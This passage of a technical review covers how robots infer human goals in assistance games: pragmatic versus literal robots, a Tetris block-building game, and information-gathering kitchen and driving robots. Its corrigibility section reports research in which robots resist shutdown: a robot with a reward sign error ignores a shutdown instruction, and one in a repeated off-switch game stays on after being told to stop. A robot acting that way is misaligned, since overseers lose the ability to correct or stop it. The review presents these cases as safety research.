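Later work is more encouraging about better human models. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove a negative result. For any small error in the model, they can construct a human whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. But this human has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes, which they think is unlikely in practice. They then assume that people's choices change smoothly with the reward, so that an option that loses appeal as a reward rises does not regain it as the reward rises further. More precisely, the logarithm of each action's probability has to be strongly concave in $\theta$. In that case,

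$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's action probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's, $\pi^*$, and $c$ is the strength of the concavity.

They tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the robot's model of the human step by step from a near-expert towards this imitation. As they did, the robot's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's example, because the theorem only limits the error, and below that limit a better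 predictor can still be worse for inference.

### One look, one guess

The tile test leaves out most of what happens when two partners work together. The person completes the route alone, the robot names one reward function, and the researchers score that guess once. The robot never acts on its belief, so the person cannot see a mistake and correct it. The score also hides overconfidence because it counts only the most probable answer, so a robot that is 51 percent sure gets the same score as one that is 99 percent sure.

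The ranking covers joint tasks, because it holds for any shared payoff. But the finding that a literal robot does just as well with real teachers comes from this one task, where every route reaches the goal whatever the robot infers. In Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen, by contrast, the team lost its soup because of how the literal robot interpreted a single pause.

However, more observations would not necessarily help a pragmatic robot. Suppose the robot by the lawn watches the same person every day and allows for a 1 percent chance of a slip. The person is literal and happy with the grass, so they walk on it about half the time. For the pragmatic robot, a day on the pavement multiplies the odds that the grass is off limits by 99, and a day on the grass divides them by 99, so its belief keeps swinging and never settles. For a literal robot, a day on the pavement only doubles those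 odds, while a day on the grass divides them by 50, so it soon learns that the grass is fine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* presents the pragmatic robot's stronger reactions as an advantage because they make it easier to steer. However, a person can only steer it if they know that it is reading their walk as a message.

People who judge the same routes don't seem to have this problem. In their 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed 464 routes from the tile experiment to new participants, who each watched one and judged which colours were safe. Routes from the teaching group raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5. The researchers also told some observers that the person who made the route knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours. This raised the odds by a factor of 1.14, and the researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on whether the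 person really had been teaching. Perhaps the instruction just made observers pay closer attention. People may also be more willing than the robot to drop the assumption that they are being taught when a route doesn't look like a lesson.

### Learning how each person teaches

A robot could do the same if it treated the person's way of teaching as something else to infer. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), various irrational habits changed how well a robot could infer rewards, but wrongly assuming a Boltzmann human hurt inference much more than any of them did. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann human concludes that the bigger reward can't be worth much more to that person.

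Milli and Dragan's mixture model does not solve this, because it uses the same $\alpha$ for everyone. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, let the robot learn about each person separately. It keeps a joint belief about what the person wants, $\theta$, and how they teach, $m$, and updates both after every action:

$$b'(\theta,m)\propto b(\theta,m)\,\pi^H(a\mid s,\theta,m)$$

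This would stop the robot's belief about the grass from swinging back and forth in the lawn example. Suppose the robot starts out undecided both about whether the person minds walking on the grass and about whether the person is teaching. After the person walks on the pavement one day and on the grass another, the robot is 93 percent sure that the grass is fine and 89 percent sure that the person is happy with the grass and not teaching. This is because someone who avoids the grass would be unlikely to do both, as would a teacher who is happy to walk on it.

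In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person points to one screw that counts as short, and the robot then sorts ten screws into short and long. An informative teacher tends to point to the longest of the short screws, which shows the robot where the boundary is. Another kind of teacher points to any short screw at random. Across 100,000 simulated people, the robot that learned each person's style made fewer errors than robots that assumed one style for everybody. Over time it did better than a robot that assumed everyone was informative, even when 90 percent of people were informative and the learning robot had expected only half to be. After the first screw, though, it did no better than a robot that averaged over the two styles. It needed several examples from the same person, and a robot scored on a single route does not have those. The tile data contain eight routes from each participant,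 so a robot could in principle learn someone's style from the early routes and use it on the rest.

In a second simulation, people labelled each square of a grid with a direction to move, and leaned to varying degrees towards squares with high or low rewards. The robot that learned their style lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme. This held for 4, 8 and 16 reward features, and when people made random moves that the robot's model did not account for. All these people were simulated, and Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that a real person's style may not be among those the robot considers. The tile results suggest that this will be common. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, add that a demonstrator could remove the doubt by making clear that they are trying to communicate, though their experiments mostly cover simpler cases.

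Milli and Dragan would rather make robots easier to teach, and suggest that simpler robots may be better if people can predict what the robots will learn. A robot could also be easier to teach if it told people what it has understood. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the robot corrects a teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it knows. In an earlier human study of this method, people taught more informatively when the robot considered their possible biases in choosing its statements.

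A robot can also look for what a person has left out, without deciding whether they meant to teach. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot compares several demonstrations. If people handle some feature of the task similarly each time, the demonstrations probably specify it well. If they handle it differently across demonstrations, the robot says in words that it is unsure about that feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. This recovered the true reward significantly better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* starts from a similar problem, but has the person choose between two possible motions, which takes less effort than another demonstration. The robot by the lawn could show one path over the grass and one around it, and ask which the person prefers.

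## Block building: breaking a limit on what actions reveal

Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot has a better worst case than a pragmatic one when it doesn't know whether people are teaching. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, describes a building task in which a person may have no move that gets a literal robot to build the right shape, while they always have one with a pragmatic robot.

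The person and the robot take turns adding blocks to make one of two four-block shapes from the video game Tetris. Only the person knows which one, and they don't mind where it stands or which way it faces, as long as it is upright. The robot therefore learns nothing from the person's first block, because both shapes start with a block somewhere on the table. Both shapes also have a block on top of the first and a block beside it, so the robot can safely add either. Lazarski and Fisac suppose it adds the one on top.

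The two blocks now form a stack, and each partner has one block left to place, the person first. Shape A needs both of these blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared reward and each wrong one subtracts 1:

$$R_A=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{bmatrix},\qquad R_B=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The rows are the person's choice (side, then top) and the columns are the robot's. For example, if both put their blocks on top, they lose 2 when the person wants A. When the person wants B, they get 0, because one block is right and the other is wrong.

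### A ceiling on the robot's belief

A perfectly rational literal human who wants A puts their block at the side, the only placement that helps. One who wants B could start with either placement, so they choose the side half the time. If the robot's belief in A was $b$ beforehand, a side block changes it to

$$\frac{b}{b+\frac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b=0.2$, this is 0.33. The literal robot places the last block next. Another side block is worth 2 if the person wants A and 0 if they want B, and a top block is worth the reverse. The robot therefore chooses the side only if its belief in A is above one half. At 0.33, it puts the block on top, which completes shape B.

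If the person starts with a top block instead, the robot becomes certain that they want B, because a literal human who wanted A would never do that. The robot then adds a side block, which again produces shape B. The same thing happens whenever $b$ is below 1/3, where $2b/(1+b)$ equals one half.

Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The person can't raise it by acting more carefully, because $2b/(1+b)$ is already the result for a person who never errs. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and judges each placement only by whether their own block is right, a side block raises the robot's belief from 0.2 to 0.31 when $\beta=1$. No value of $\beta$ raises it past 0.33.

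More generally, suppose $k$ actions are best for the goal the person has, $m$ are best for the only alternative, and the person takes an action that is best for both. The robot's belief in the true goal then approaches

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k\,(1-b)}$$

as the human becomes perfectly rational. In the block game, $k=1$ and $m=2$. If $k=m$, the belief stays at $b$, as it did when the person cut fruit for either of two breakfasts. With a longer list of goals, the belief stays below 1 as long as the action is also best for at least one other goal.

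The ceiling also depends on how the designer counts placements. If the robot counted each of the stack's four sides as a separate placement for a side block, someone who wants A would have four best placements and someone who wants B would have five. A side block would then raise a belief in A from 0.2 to only 0.24, and the literal robot would still choose B for any $b$ below 4/9. Lazarski and Fisac avoid this by treating placements as the same if turning or moving the structure makes them match.

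Some evidence suggests that people also group similar options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another group of 37 people had two extra routes on the right, much like the one already there, and 41 percent of them went left. For this second group, a Boltzmann model that counts every route separately predicts 23 percent. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives less weight to options that resemble others, predicts 47.5 percent, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41 percent.

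### How a side block comes to mean A

The pragmatic robot overcomes the limit by working through four levels of reasoning, which Lazarski and Fisac label with a letter (H for human, R for robot) and a number for the level.

| Level | Player | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Literal human | Places blocks as if building alone |
| R1 | Literal robot | Updates its belief as if the person were H0, then takes better actions with higher probability |
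| H2 | Pedagogic human | Predicts R1's reply to each placement and favours the placement with the best result |
| R3 | Pragmatic robot | Updates its belief as if the person were H2, then takes the best action |

Only R3 ever places a block. It simulates the other three players to work out what the person's placement means.

H0 considers only what a person could earn alone. R1, H2 and R3 judge an action by what the team would earn if the robot knew the goal from the next step onwards. This assumption usually overstates a plan's value, because a robot's uncertainty rarely disappears so quickly. It makes no difference in the block game, since the shape is complete after this step. These three players can read the values straight from the two matrices.

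Take $b=0.2$ again, and let R1 choose by the Boltzmann rule with its own rationality parameter, $\beta^R=1$. After a side block, R1's belief in A is 1/3, so it values another side block at 0.67 and a top block at 1.33. It chooses the side with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.33-0.67}}\approx0.34$$

After a top block, R1 is certain of B, but it still puts a second block on top with probability 0.12. The pedagogic human uses these probabilities to calculate the expected reward of each placement:

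| Person wants | Start with a side block | Start with a top block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A pedagogic human who wants A therefore starts at the side, and one who wants B starts on top. Someone building B alone would have no reason to prefer the top, but the pedagogic human does because a top block makes the literal robot more confident that the goal is B, and so less likely to ruin it.

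R3 can now interpret a side block. As the human's own rationality parameter, $\beta^H$, grows without bound, the probability that someone who wants B starts at the side falls to zero. The robot's belief in A after a side block becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0}=1$$

It adds another side block and completes shape A. The result is the same for any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1.

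The argument relies on R1's occasional mistakes. If R1 always took the action it thought best, it would build B whatever the person did. Someone who wants A would then earn 0 with either placement and someone who wants B would earn 2 with either, so neither would have a reason to prefer one placement. Once R3 interprets a side block as A, the code no longer depends on those mistakes. Someone who wants B would now get the wrong shape by starting with a side block, so they have a good reason to start on top. The pair has reached the kind of stable solution that Fisac and colleagues calculated for their kitchen task, but after one round of reasoning instead of searching for a fixed point at every turn. The reverse code, in which a top block means A, would be useless because placing a block on top spoils shape A.

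### Signals that cost nothing

Lazarski and Fisac then ask which other games a robot can solve in this way. They say that an action has pedagogic leverage towards a goal if a pedagogic human with that goal might choose it and a pedagogic human with any other goal would not. To find such actions, the robot first collects the best ones for each goal:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\arg\max_{a^H}Q^{H2}(s,b,a^H;\theta)$$

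Here $Q^{H2}$ is the expected reward that the pedagogic human calculates. The actions in $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ count as signals for $\theta$ only if none of them is also best for another goal. In the block game, $\mathcal{L}(A)$ contains only the side block and $\mathcal{L}(B)$ only the top block.

The signals must also be free. Let $V^O(s;\theta)$ be the most that the team could earn if the robot knew the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac speak of zero-cost pedagogy if, for every goal $\theta$ and every action $a^H$ in $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$,

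$$\max_{a^R}Q^O(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)=V^O(s;\theta)$$

where $Q^O$ is the value of a pair of actions when the robot knows the goal. This holds for the blocks. A side block can still lead to the full reward of 2 for shape A, and a top block can still lead to 2 for shape B.

The condition doesn't hold for the paperclips and staples game. At $\theta=0.52$, the human gives up 0.04 to inform the robot. If the robot already knew $\theta$, it would make 50 of each item anyway, and the human could make two paperclips instead. Even this small loss excludes the game.

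An assistance game is action-separable if every goal has its own signals and sending any of them loses no reward. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in such a game the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot, both perfectly rational, are an optimal pair. The human's action identifies the goal, so the robot becomes certain of it and responds as well as possible. Because the signal loses no reward, the team earns exactly $V^O(s;\theta)$, the most any pair could earn even if the robot knew the goal from the start. Since the partners share this reward, neither can do better by changing policy alone.

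The theorem covers the rest of the game as well as the current step. After the signal, the robot has no uncertainty left, so the pair can plan as a single decision-maker who knows the goal, without the planning over beliefs that made the kitchens so hard to solve.

Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR), checks whether a game qualifies:

1. For each human action, calculate the literal robot's belief and its noisy reply.
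2. For each goal, find the actions that are best for the pedagogic human.
3. Stop if any of these actions already belongs to another goal, or if it rules out the full reward.
4. Otherwise, return the list of signals for each goal.

A robot with this list can look up what the person's action means and respond as if it had always known the goal. The running time is

$$O\big(|\Theta|\,|A^H|\,|A^R|\big)$$

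which is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each partner. With 20 goals and 20 actions each, that is 8,000 combinations. A planner that searched through every pair of a decision rule and a robot action would face $20^{21}$, or more than $10^{27}$.

The algorithm is this fast only because so few games qualify. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so the human must have at least as many distinct actions as there are goals. A kitchen with two ingredients gives the human three actions, so it can qualify with at most three recipes. The games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used to prove that assistance games are hard in general gave the human too few signals for all the preferences. For games like these, PPBR reports that the conditions fail and returns no policy.

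### What "corrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic robot corrigible because the person can lead it to either shape, whatever it believed at first. Lazarski's undergraduate thesis on the same results, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), calls it "corrigible by design".

The word "corrigible" usually means something broader. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives to resist being shut down or changed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) lists four requirements. The system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and no incentive to prevent this, to press the button itself, or to build other systems that ignore shutdown commands.

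Carey shows that a robot in an assistance game can fail all four if its reward function contains an error. In one example, the robot has a one in ten chance of a sign error. A robot with the error calculates an average gain of 28 from an action that can leave the person 50 worse off, so it ignores the instruction to shut down. It has no reason to reconsider because it doesn't know that its reward function may be wrong.

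The block game rules out this kind of error because the robot has the right reward matrices and knows that the person wants A or B. The robot must also start by giving both shapes some probability, since Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. A person who wants a third shape, or wants the robot to stop, can't show this by placing a block. Lazarski and Fisac exclude unusual moves, such as putting a block far from the others, because these would be very unlikely for either goal. They expect that a robot that saw one would usually lose confidence and do nothing.

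Even in games about shutdown, a proof of corrigibility can fail after small changes to the rules. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed that an uncertain robot will let a rational human switch it off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, extends this game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, the robot does better by staying on and proposing the other one. The post restores corrigibility by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down", so the robot no longer has to interpret one signal as either of two different wishes.

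Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* produces this behaviour through five separate rewards in a strict order of priority, rather than relying on the robot's uncertainty. Among them are rewards for deferring to people and for keeping the off switch accessible. Lazarski and Fisac's robot is rewarded only for building the right shape, so its corrigibility comes entirely from how it interprets blocks.

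### Who gains and who loses

Lazarski and Fisac count the pragmatic robot's stronger reactions as an advantage, but they don't calculate how much reward these reactions lose when the person isn't teaching. The following figures are not in their paper but follow from the two reward matrices, assuming $b=0.2$ and players who never make mistakes.

| Human | Robot | Reward if the person wants A | Reward if the person wants B | Average |
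|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow the order that Milli and Dragan proved for any shared payoff, with a tie in the middle because the literal robot builds B whether or not the person is teaching. The pragmatic robot earns 0.4 more than the literal one when the person is teaching and 0.4 less when the person isn't.

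People who want A get it from the pragmatic robot even if they aren't teaching, since they always start at the side. All the losses come from people who want B and aren't teaching. Half of them start at the side, which the robot takes as a request for A.

With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of people teach. In terms of behaviour, at least three quarters of the people who want B have to start on top. For any $b$ below 1/3, the share of teachers has to exceed

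$$\frac{1-3b}{1-b}$$

This is 78 percent when $b=0.1$ and 98 percent when $b=0.01$. The rarer shape A is, the more people will ask for it by accident and the fewer will benefit from being able to ask for it. When $b$ is above 1/3, the two robots always place the same block, so it doesn't matter which one the designer chooses.

The claim of corrigibility therefore holds in a narrow sense. Unlike the literal robot, the pragmatic robot gives everyone a way to get either shape. But someone who wants shape B and doesn't know that a side block now means A may start with one and get A, whereas the literal robot would have finished B from either start.

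### How reliable the person has to be

The certainty in Lazarski and Fisac's theorem also depends on the limit of perfect rationality. Suppose a teacher follows the code but misplaces one block in a hundred. If the robot's initial belief in A was 0.2, a side block should raise it to 0.96. If the initial belief was 0.01, a side block should raise it only to 0.5, because half of all side blocks would be mistakes by people who want B. A robot that uses the limiting policy is certain of A in both cases.

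Lazarski and Fisac also calculate beliefs for people with a finite $\beta^H$. These depend on $\beta^R$, which sets how reliably the imagined literal robot takes its best action. When $b$ is below 1/3 and $\beta^R$ is large, that robot's probability of answering a side block with another side block is roughly

$$e^{-\kappa\beta^R},\qquad \kappa=\frac{2(1-3b)}{1+b}$$

This small probability is the pedagogic human's only reason to prefer one placement to the other. As the probability shrinks, the human has to notice smaller differences in expected reward, so $\beta^H$ must grow exponentially with $\beta^R$. A very small $\beta^R$ causes a milder version of the problem, because a robot that acts almost at random hardly responds to signals.

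Their equations give these values for $b=0.2$:

| $\beta^R$ | $\beta^H$ needed for 99 percent belief in A after a side block |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 5 | 87 |
| 10 | 2,350 |

With $b=0.01$ and $\beta^R=1$, $\beta^H$ has to reach about 270 before the robot assigns A a higher probability than B. By comparison, a human with $\beta=5$ was already very reliable in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task, although the scale of the rewards affects these numbers.

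Lazarski and Fisac set $\beta^R=1$ for most of their calculations, which avoids the worst of the problem. But the parameter also represents what people expect of the robot. If people think a literal robot would almost never depart from its best guess, they have little reason to work out the code in this way. People who already know the code from practice have a much easier choice, since they would lose the whole reward of 2 if they sent the pragmatic robot a wrong signal.

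### Do people use free signals?

Lazarski and Fisac calculated the robots' beliefs for a range of priors and values of $\beta^H$. The results confirm the ceiling for the literal robot and show that the pragmatic robot passes it. They did no study with people, so the results can't show whether someone who wants B would start with a top block.

In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of people play an online game with ten coloured blocks in three rooms. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and moved one block per turn. The other could help by moving a block, or pass. The researchers encouraged the players to cooperate but didn't ask anyone to teach.

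In one example, the player with this goal could move a blue block straight to room C or move a green block off a blue one. Both moves bring the goal one step closer, but the blue move fits only six of the 48 possible goals, while the green move fits twelve. When players made a useful first move, it tended to rule out significantly more goals than a random useful move would. Action-separable games require this kind of signal, which doesn't delay the goal, and people used it without prompting. However, their partners were people, and doing better than chance is a much weaker result than the three quarters that the pragmatic robot needs when $b=0.2$.

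The helpers were also more cautious than the pragmatic robot. They passed on more than 40 percent of their first turns and helped more as the game went on. Kumar and Steyvers suggest that the helpers were waiting for more evidence, which makes sense when even an informative move leaves six possible goals.

The block game would have the same difficulty if a person might also want a third shape, C, a tower with both remaining blocks on top. Someone who wants C would have to start with a top block, because a side block would spoil the tower. Someone who wants B could start at the side, like someone who wants A, or on top, like someone who wants C. Either way, one of the two placements would fit two shapes. Lazarski and Fisac call this split leverage. The action still rules out some goals, but the robot has to learn the rest from later moves. Lazarski and Fisac leave it to future research to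 develop a version of the algorithm that works over several steps.

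## Thirty recipes: a robot that acts so the human's next move is revealing

In the block game, the robot started with a block that both shapes needed, then learned about the person's goal from their next move. Longer tasks offer many such opening moves, and the robot's choice among them affects how much it learns, because each step it completes leaves one fewer for the person to do.

### Crust first, filling later

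*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020), argues that a robot unsure what a person wants should start with the work that all the options share. In its main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice. It can't reach her at the office, so it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot can make that first, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie.

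The two-stage design that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues criticised, in which a robot infers the reward and then acts on it, can't produce this plan. Shah calls this design reward learning and treats the stages as separate modules. The first module may pass on an uncertain conclusion, such as a probability for each filling. But the second module's actions don't include asking Alice a question, so it can't plan to ask one partway through. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a much larger version that AI researchers once considered, which would have inferred human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet.

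Some invented times illustrate the drawback of the separation. Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking the pie take another, and Alice gets home in an hour. A robot that waits for her answer before it starts will serve the pie after three hours. One that guesses the filling and starts at once will serve it after two, but will be right only one time in three. The robot that starts with the crust serves the right pie after two hours.

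Shah and colleagues also considered alternating the two modules, with perhaps ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting, and concluded that this doesn't work either. The modules still don't communicate, so the acting module can't plan around what the robot will learn later. Instead of stopping after the crust, it may add whichever filling seems most likely.

In an assistance game, asking a question is another action, and the robot asks when the answer will improve what it does next. This also keeps it from asking too many questions. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function before acting, so it asks when they like to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if Martians landed. A robot that plans ahead can put off the last question until it needs the answer.

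The argument is about what an ideal robot would do, which Shah acknowledges is intractable to compute in general. Practical assistants rely on shortcuts, and the shortcut Fern and colleagues used left out the value of gathering information.

### Braking to test a driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, put that value back by rewarding the robot directly for becoming less uncertain:

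$$r=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $H(b_t)$ is the entropy of the robot's belief at step $t$, $r_{\text{goal}}$ is its ordinary reward, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that reward. The robot is a car that has to infer whether another driver is attentive or distracted. For each manoeuvre it could make over the next few moments, it predicts how each kind of driver would respond, and it favours manoeuvres for which the responses would clearly differ. In simulation, the car nudged into the other driver's lane, braked in front of them, or inched into an intersection.

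Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car identified both states more accurately than a car that only observed. Averaged over the two cars, the estimated probability of attentiveness was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The differences were highly significant, but the analysis used many readings from the same eight people, and there were only two states to distinguish. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the idea to groups of people.

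A robot may not need a separate reward for gathering information. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained an assistant on a shared reward alone, in a game where only its partner knew which objects to collect. The pair gained a point for each right object and lost a point for each wrong one. In a version where both players could see only nearby cells, the pair averaged 4.7 points, of which the assistant contributed 1.9. The assistant must have learned something about which objects were right, although the scores don't show how actively it looked for clues.

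### Critical decision points

A robot in the kitchen can learn about its human partner by doing useful work, rather than by disturbing them as a probing car does to another driver. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, by the group whose robot asked about red or white sauce, tests this with a robot that asks no questions.

The method looks for critical decision points, which are states where different goals call for different next actions. The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a bank of policies, such as the various orders in which someone might gather the ingredients. Averaging over the bank for goal $g$ gives $\bar\pi_g(a\mid s,h)$, the probability that a person with that goal takes action $a$ in state $s$ after the history $h$. The robot then adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

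$$M(s,h)=\sum_{i<j}D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s,h),\,\bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s,h)\big)$$

$D$ can be any symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. A state is a critical decision point if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Two ways of making the same dish don't count as disagreement unless they also help distinguish that dish from others.

In the paper's example, the human's first action leaves parfait and oatmeal as the most likely dishes. The robot fetches a spoon, which is useful for both. The human then has to choose between sugar and salt, and fetches the sugar. Only the parfait needs sugar, so the robot fetches a glass to serve it in.

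Fetching the spoon helps the robot learn because it removes a move that would have revealed nothing. Suppose the person still needs a spoon and either salt or sugar, depending on the dish, and would fetch them in random order. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the next actions of people making each dish, which is 0 when they would behave identically and 1 when they would never do the same thing. Before the robot acts, $D$ is 0.5, because a person making either dish would go for the spoon half the time. Once the robot has fetched the spoon, $D$ is 1, because the person's next action is to fetch the salt or the sugar. If the two dishes are equally likely, this raises the average information from the person's next action from half a bit to a full bit.

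Overlap between recipes causes less trouble here than it does for a robot that only watches, because this robot does the shared steps itself. The person doesn't have to teach the robot or even know that it is uncertain.

### Looking four moves ahead

Before each of its turns, the robot builds a tree of possible futures in which its own moves alternate with the person's. It predicts the person's moves by assuming they have the goal it currently rates most likely. It scores the end of every branch, makes the first move on the best one, watches what the person does, and builds a new tree.

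A full tree would be far too large, so the robot considers only the five most common next actions, based on how often each has followed the latest steps in example meals. It looks four moves ahead, which gives at most $5^4=625$ branches. The score for each is

$$C=\lambda_1\,G(F)+\lambda_2\,\text{dissimilarity}\big(\text{bel}(h),\text{bel}(F)\big)$$

where $F$ is the sequence of future actions on that branch. The generality score $G$ estimates how often the policies in the bank would produce that sequence. The second term compares the robot's belief about the dish based on the person's past actions with the belief that the future sequence would produce. Ghose and colleagues chose the weights by experiment, with $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$.

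The signs in this formula are puzzling. The robot picks the branch with the lowest $C$, but the paper describes the robot as preferring general and informative actions, so higher scores should make a branch more likely to be chosen. The researchers compute the second term with cosine similarity, which falls as two beliefs move apart, so minimising it could favour informative futures, but the generality score would still have to be reversed.

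Calculating the beliefs exactly is also impractical, because people can do many of the steps in any order. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict the recipe from a sequence of actions, using 10,000 valid sequences for each of the 30 recipes. The network predicted the correct recipe for 83.86 percent of the sequences held back from training.

### Less than one wasted step

The 30 recipes are variants of oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie and stew. The human and the robot take turns, and the human goes first. Either can do any step, and all steps take the same time. A meal needs 18.7 steps on average. A wrong action by the robot usually wastes a turn, so a robot that got everything wrong could double the length of the task.

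The researchers compared their method with three others. The first adapts Sadigh and colagues' information-gathering approach to the kitchen. The second is an earlier version of the group's own method, which looks for critical decision points without considering the history. The third, Bayesian Delegation, infers which task each partner is working on. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported averages, assuming that partners alternate throughout and that the robot takes all the extra steps.

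| Method | Extra steps per meal | Share of the robot's turns wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 7% |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 | 55% |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 67% |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 74% |

With the full method, the robot usually first guessed the right dish within the first third of the meal and made its last wrong guess around the middle. Even so, it wasted less than one step in total. Like the robot that starts with the crust, it could be useful before it had identified the goal.

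The robot that maximised information gain did much worse, and Ghose and colleagues say that it narrowed down the list of dishes whether or not it was converging on the right one. The predictor may be partly responsible, because the future sequences it evaluates include the robot's own actions. If the robot simulates fetching an onion, the predictor may assign a higher probability to dishes that contain onion, even though the person has done nothing to suggest one. A correct Bayesian calculation would not count the robot's own choice as evidence of what the person wants.

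The comparison also favours the new method in some ways. Bayesian Delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time and can share a task. The researchers adapted it to turn-taking and let it look only two moves ahead, while the full method and the information-gain method looked four moves ahead. Sadigh and colleagues' approach was developed for driving, with continuous actions and two possible states instead of 30 recipes. The large gaps in the table therefore only show how these adapted versions compare in this kitchen.

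### What each part contributes

The researchers also tested each of the method's two terms alone. With only the generality term, the robot predicted the dish well but took many unnecessary steps, because it kept avoiding anything specific to one recipe. With only the informativeness term, it took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted the dish poorly. These results are not what the terms' names suggest. The full method did better than either term alone on every measure.

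One would expect an informativeness term to improve the predictions, so the result makes more sense if this term actually favours futures that fit what the robot already believes. The formula does this if "dissimilarity" has its ordinary meaning. The robot would then get most of its information by using up the shared steps, and the second term would make it commit to a dish.

Removing the history raised the number of extra steps from 0.70 to 9.46. Without it, the robot can combine steps that no recipe combines, such as fetching a glass and a mixing spoon. Whether an action is informative also depends on when it happens. Fetching salt reveals little if oatmeal, stew and salad are all still possible, but it identifies the recipe if only oatmeal and parfait remain.

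### Two meals with a real arm

Ghose and colleagues also made two meals with a robot arm, using artificial ingredients, beads instead of liquids, and appliances that produced no heat. The arm used an overhead camera to find the ingredients. Its partner described each action aloud and a program matched the words to the actions on its list, so the robot didn't have to recognise what its partner was doing.

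| Extra steps | Kale and tomato smoothie | Nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 1 | 3 |
| Maximising information gain | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 10 | 10 |

For the smoothie, the robot started with general jobs such as getting yogurt and water, which left the partner to add the distinctive ingredients. It was certain of the recipe by step 10. The parfait was harder to identify because the list also included another parfait, with fruit, nuts and chocolate. The robot fetched strawberries and blueberries that the partner didn't want, although the right recipe was among its top three guesses from step 6 on.

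These runs show that the planner can control a real arm, but they provide little evidence about how other people would behave, because the partner was one of the researchers and knew what the robot was trying to do. The simulated partners were even more predictable. They never made a mistake or changed their minds, and they followed scripts that specify which steps have to come in order. The predictor's training data came from the same kind of scripts.

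In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, the robot could infer from a pause which dish the human wanted. Here the rules also force the human to act every turn, which is partly why removing the shared steps works so well. A real person who finds the spoon already on the counter might stop to read the recipe or wash a bowl.

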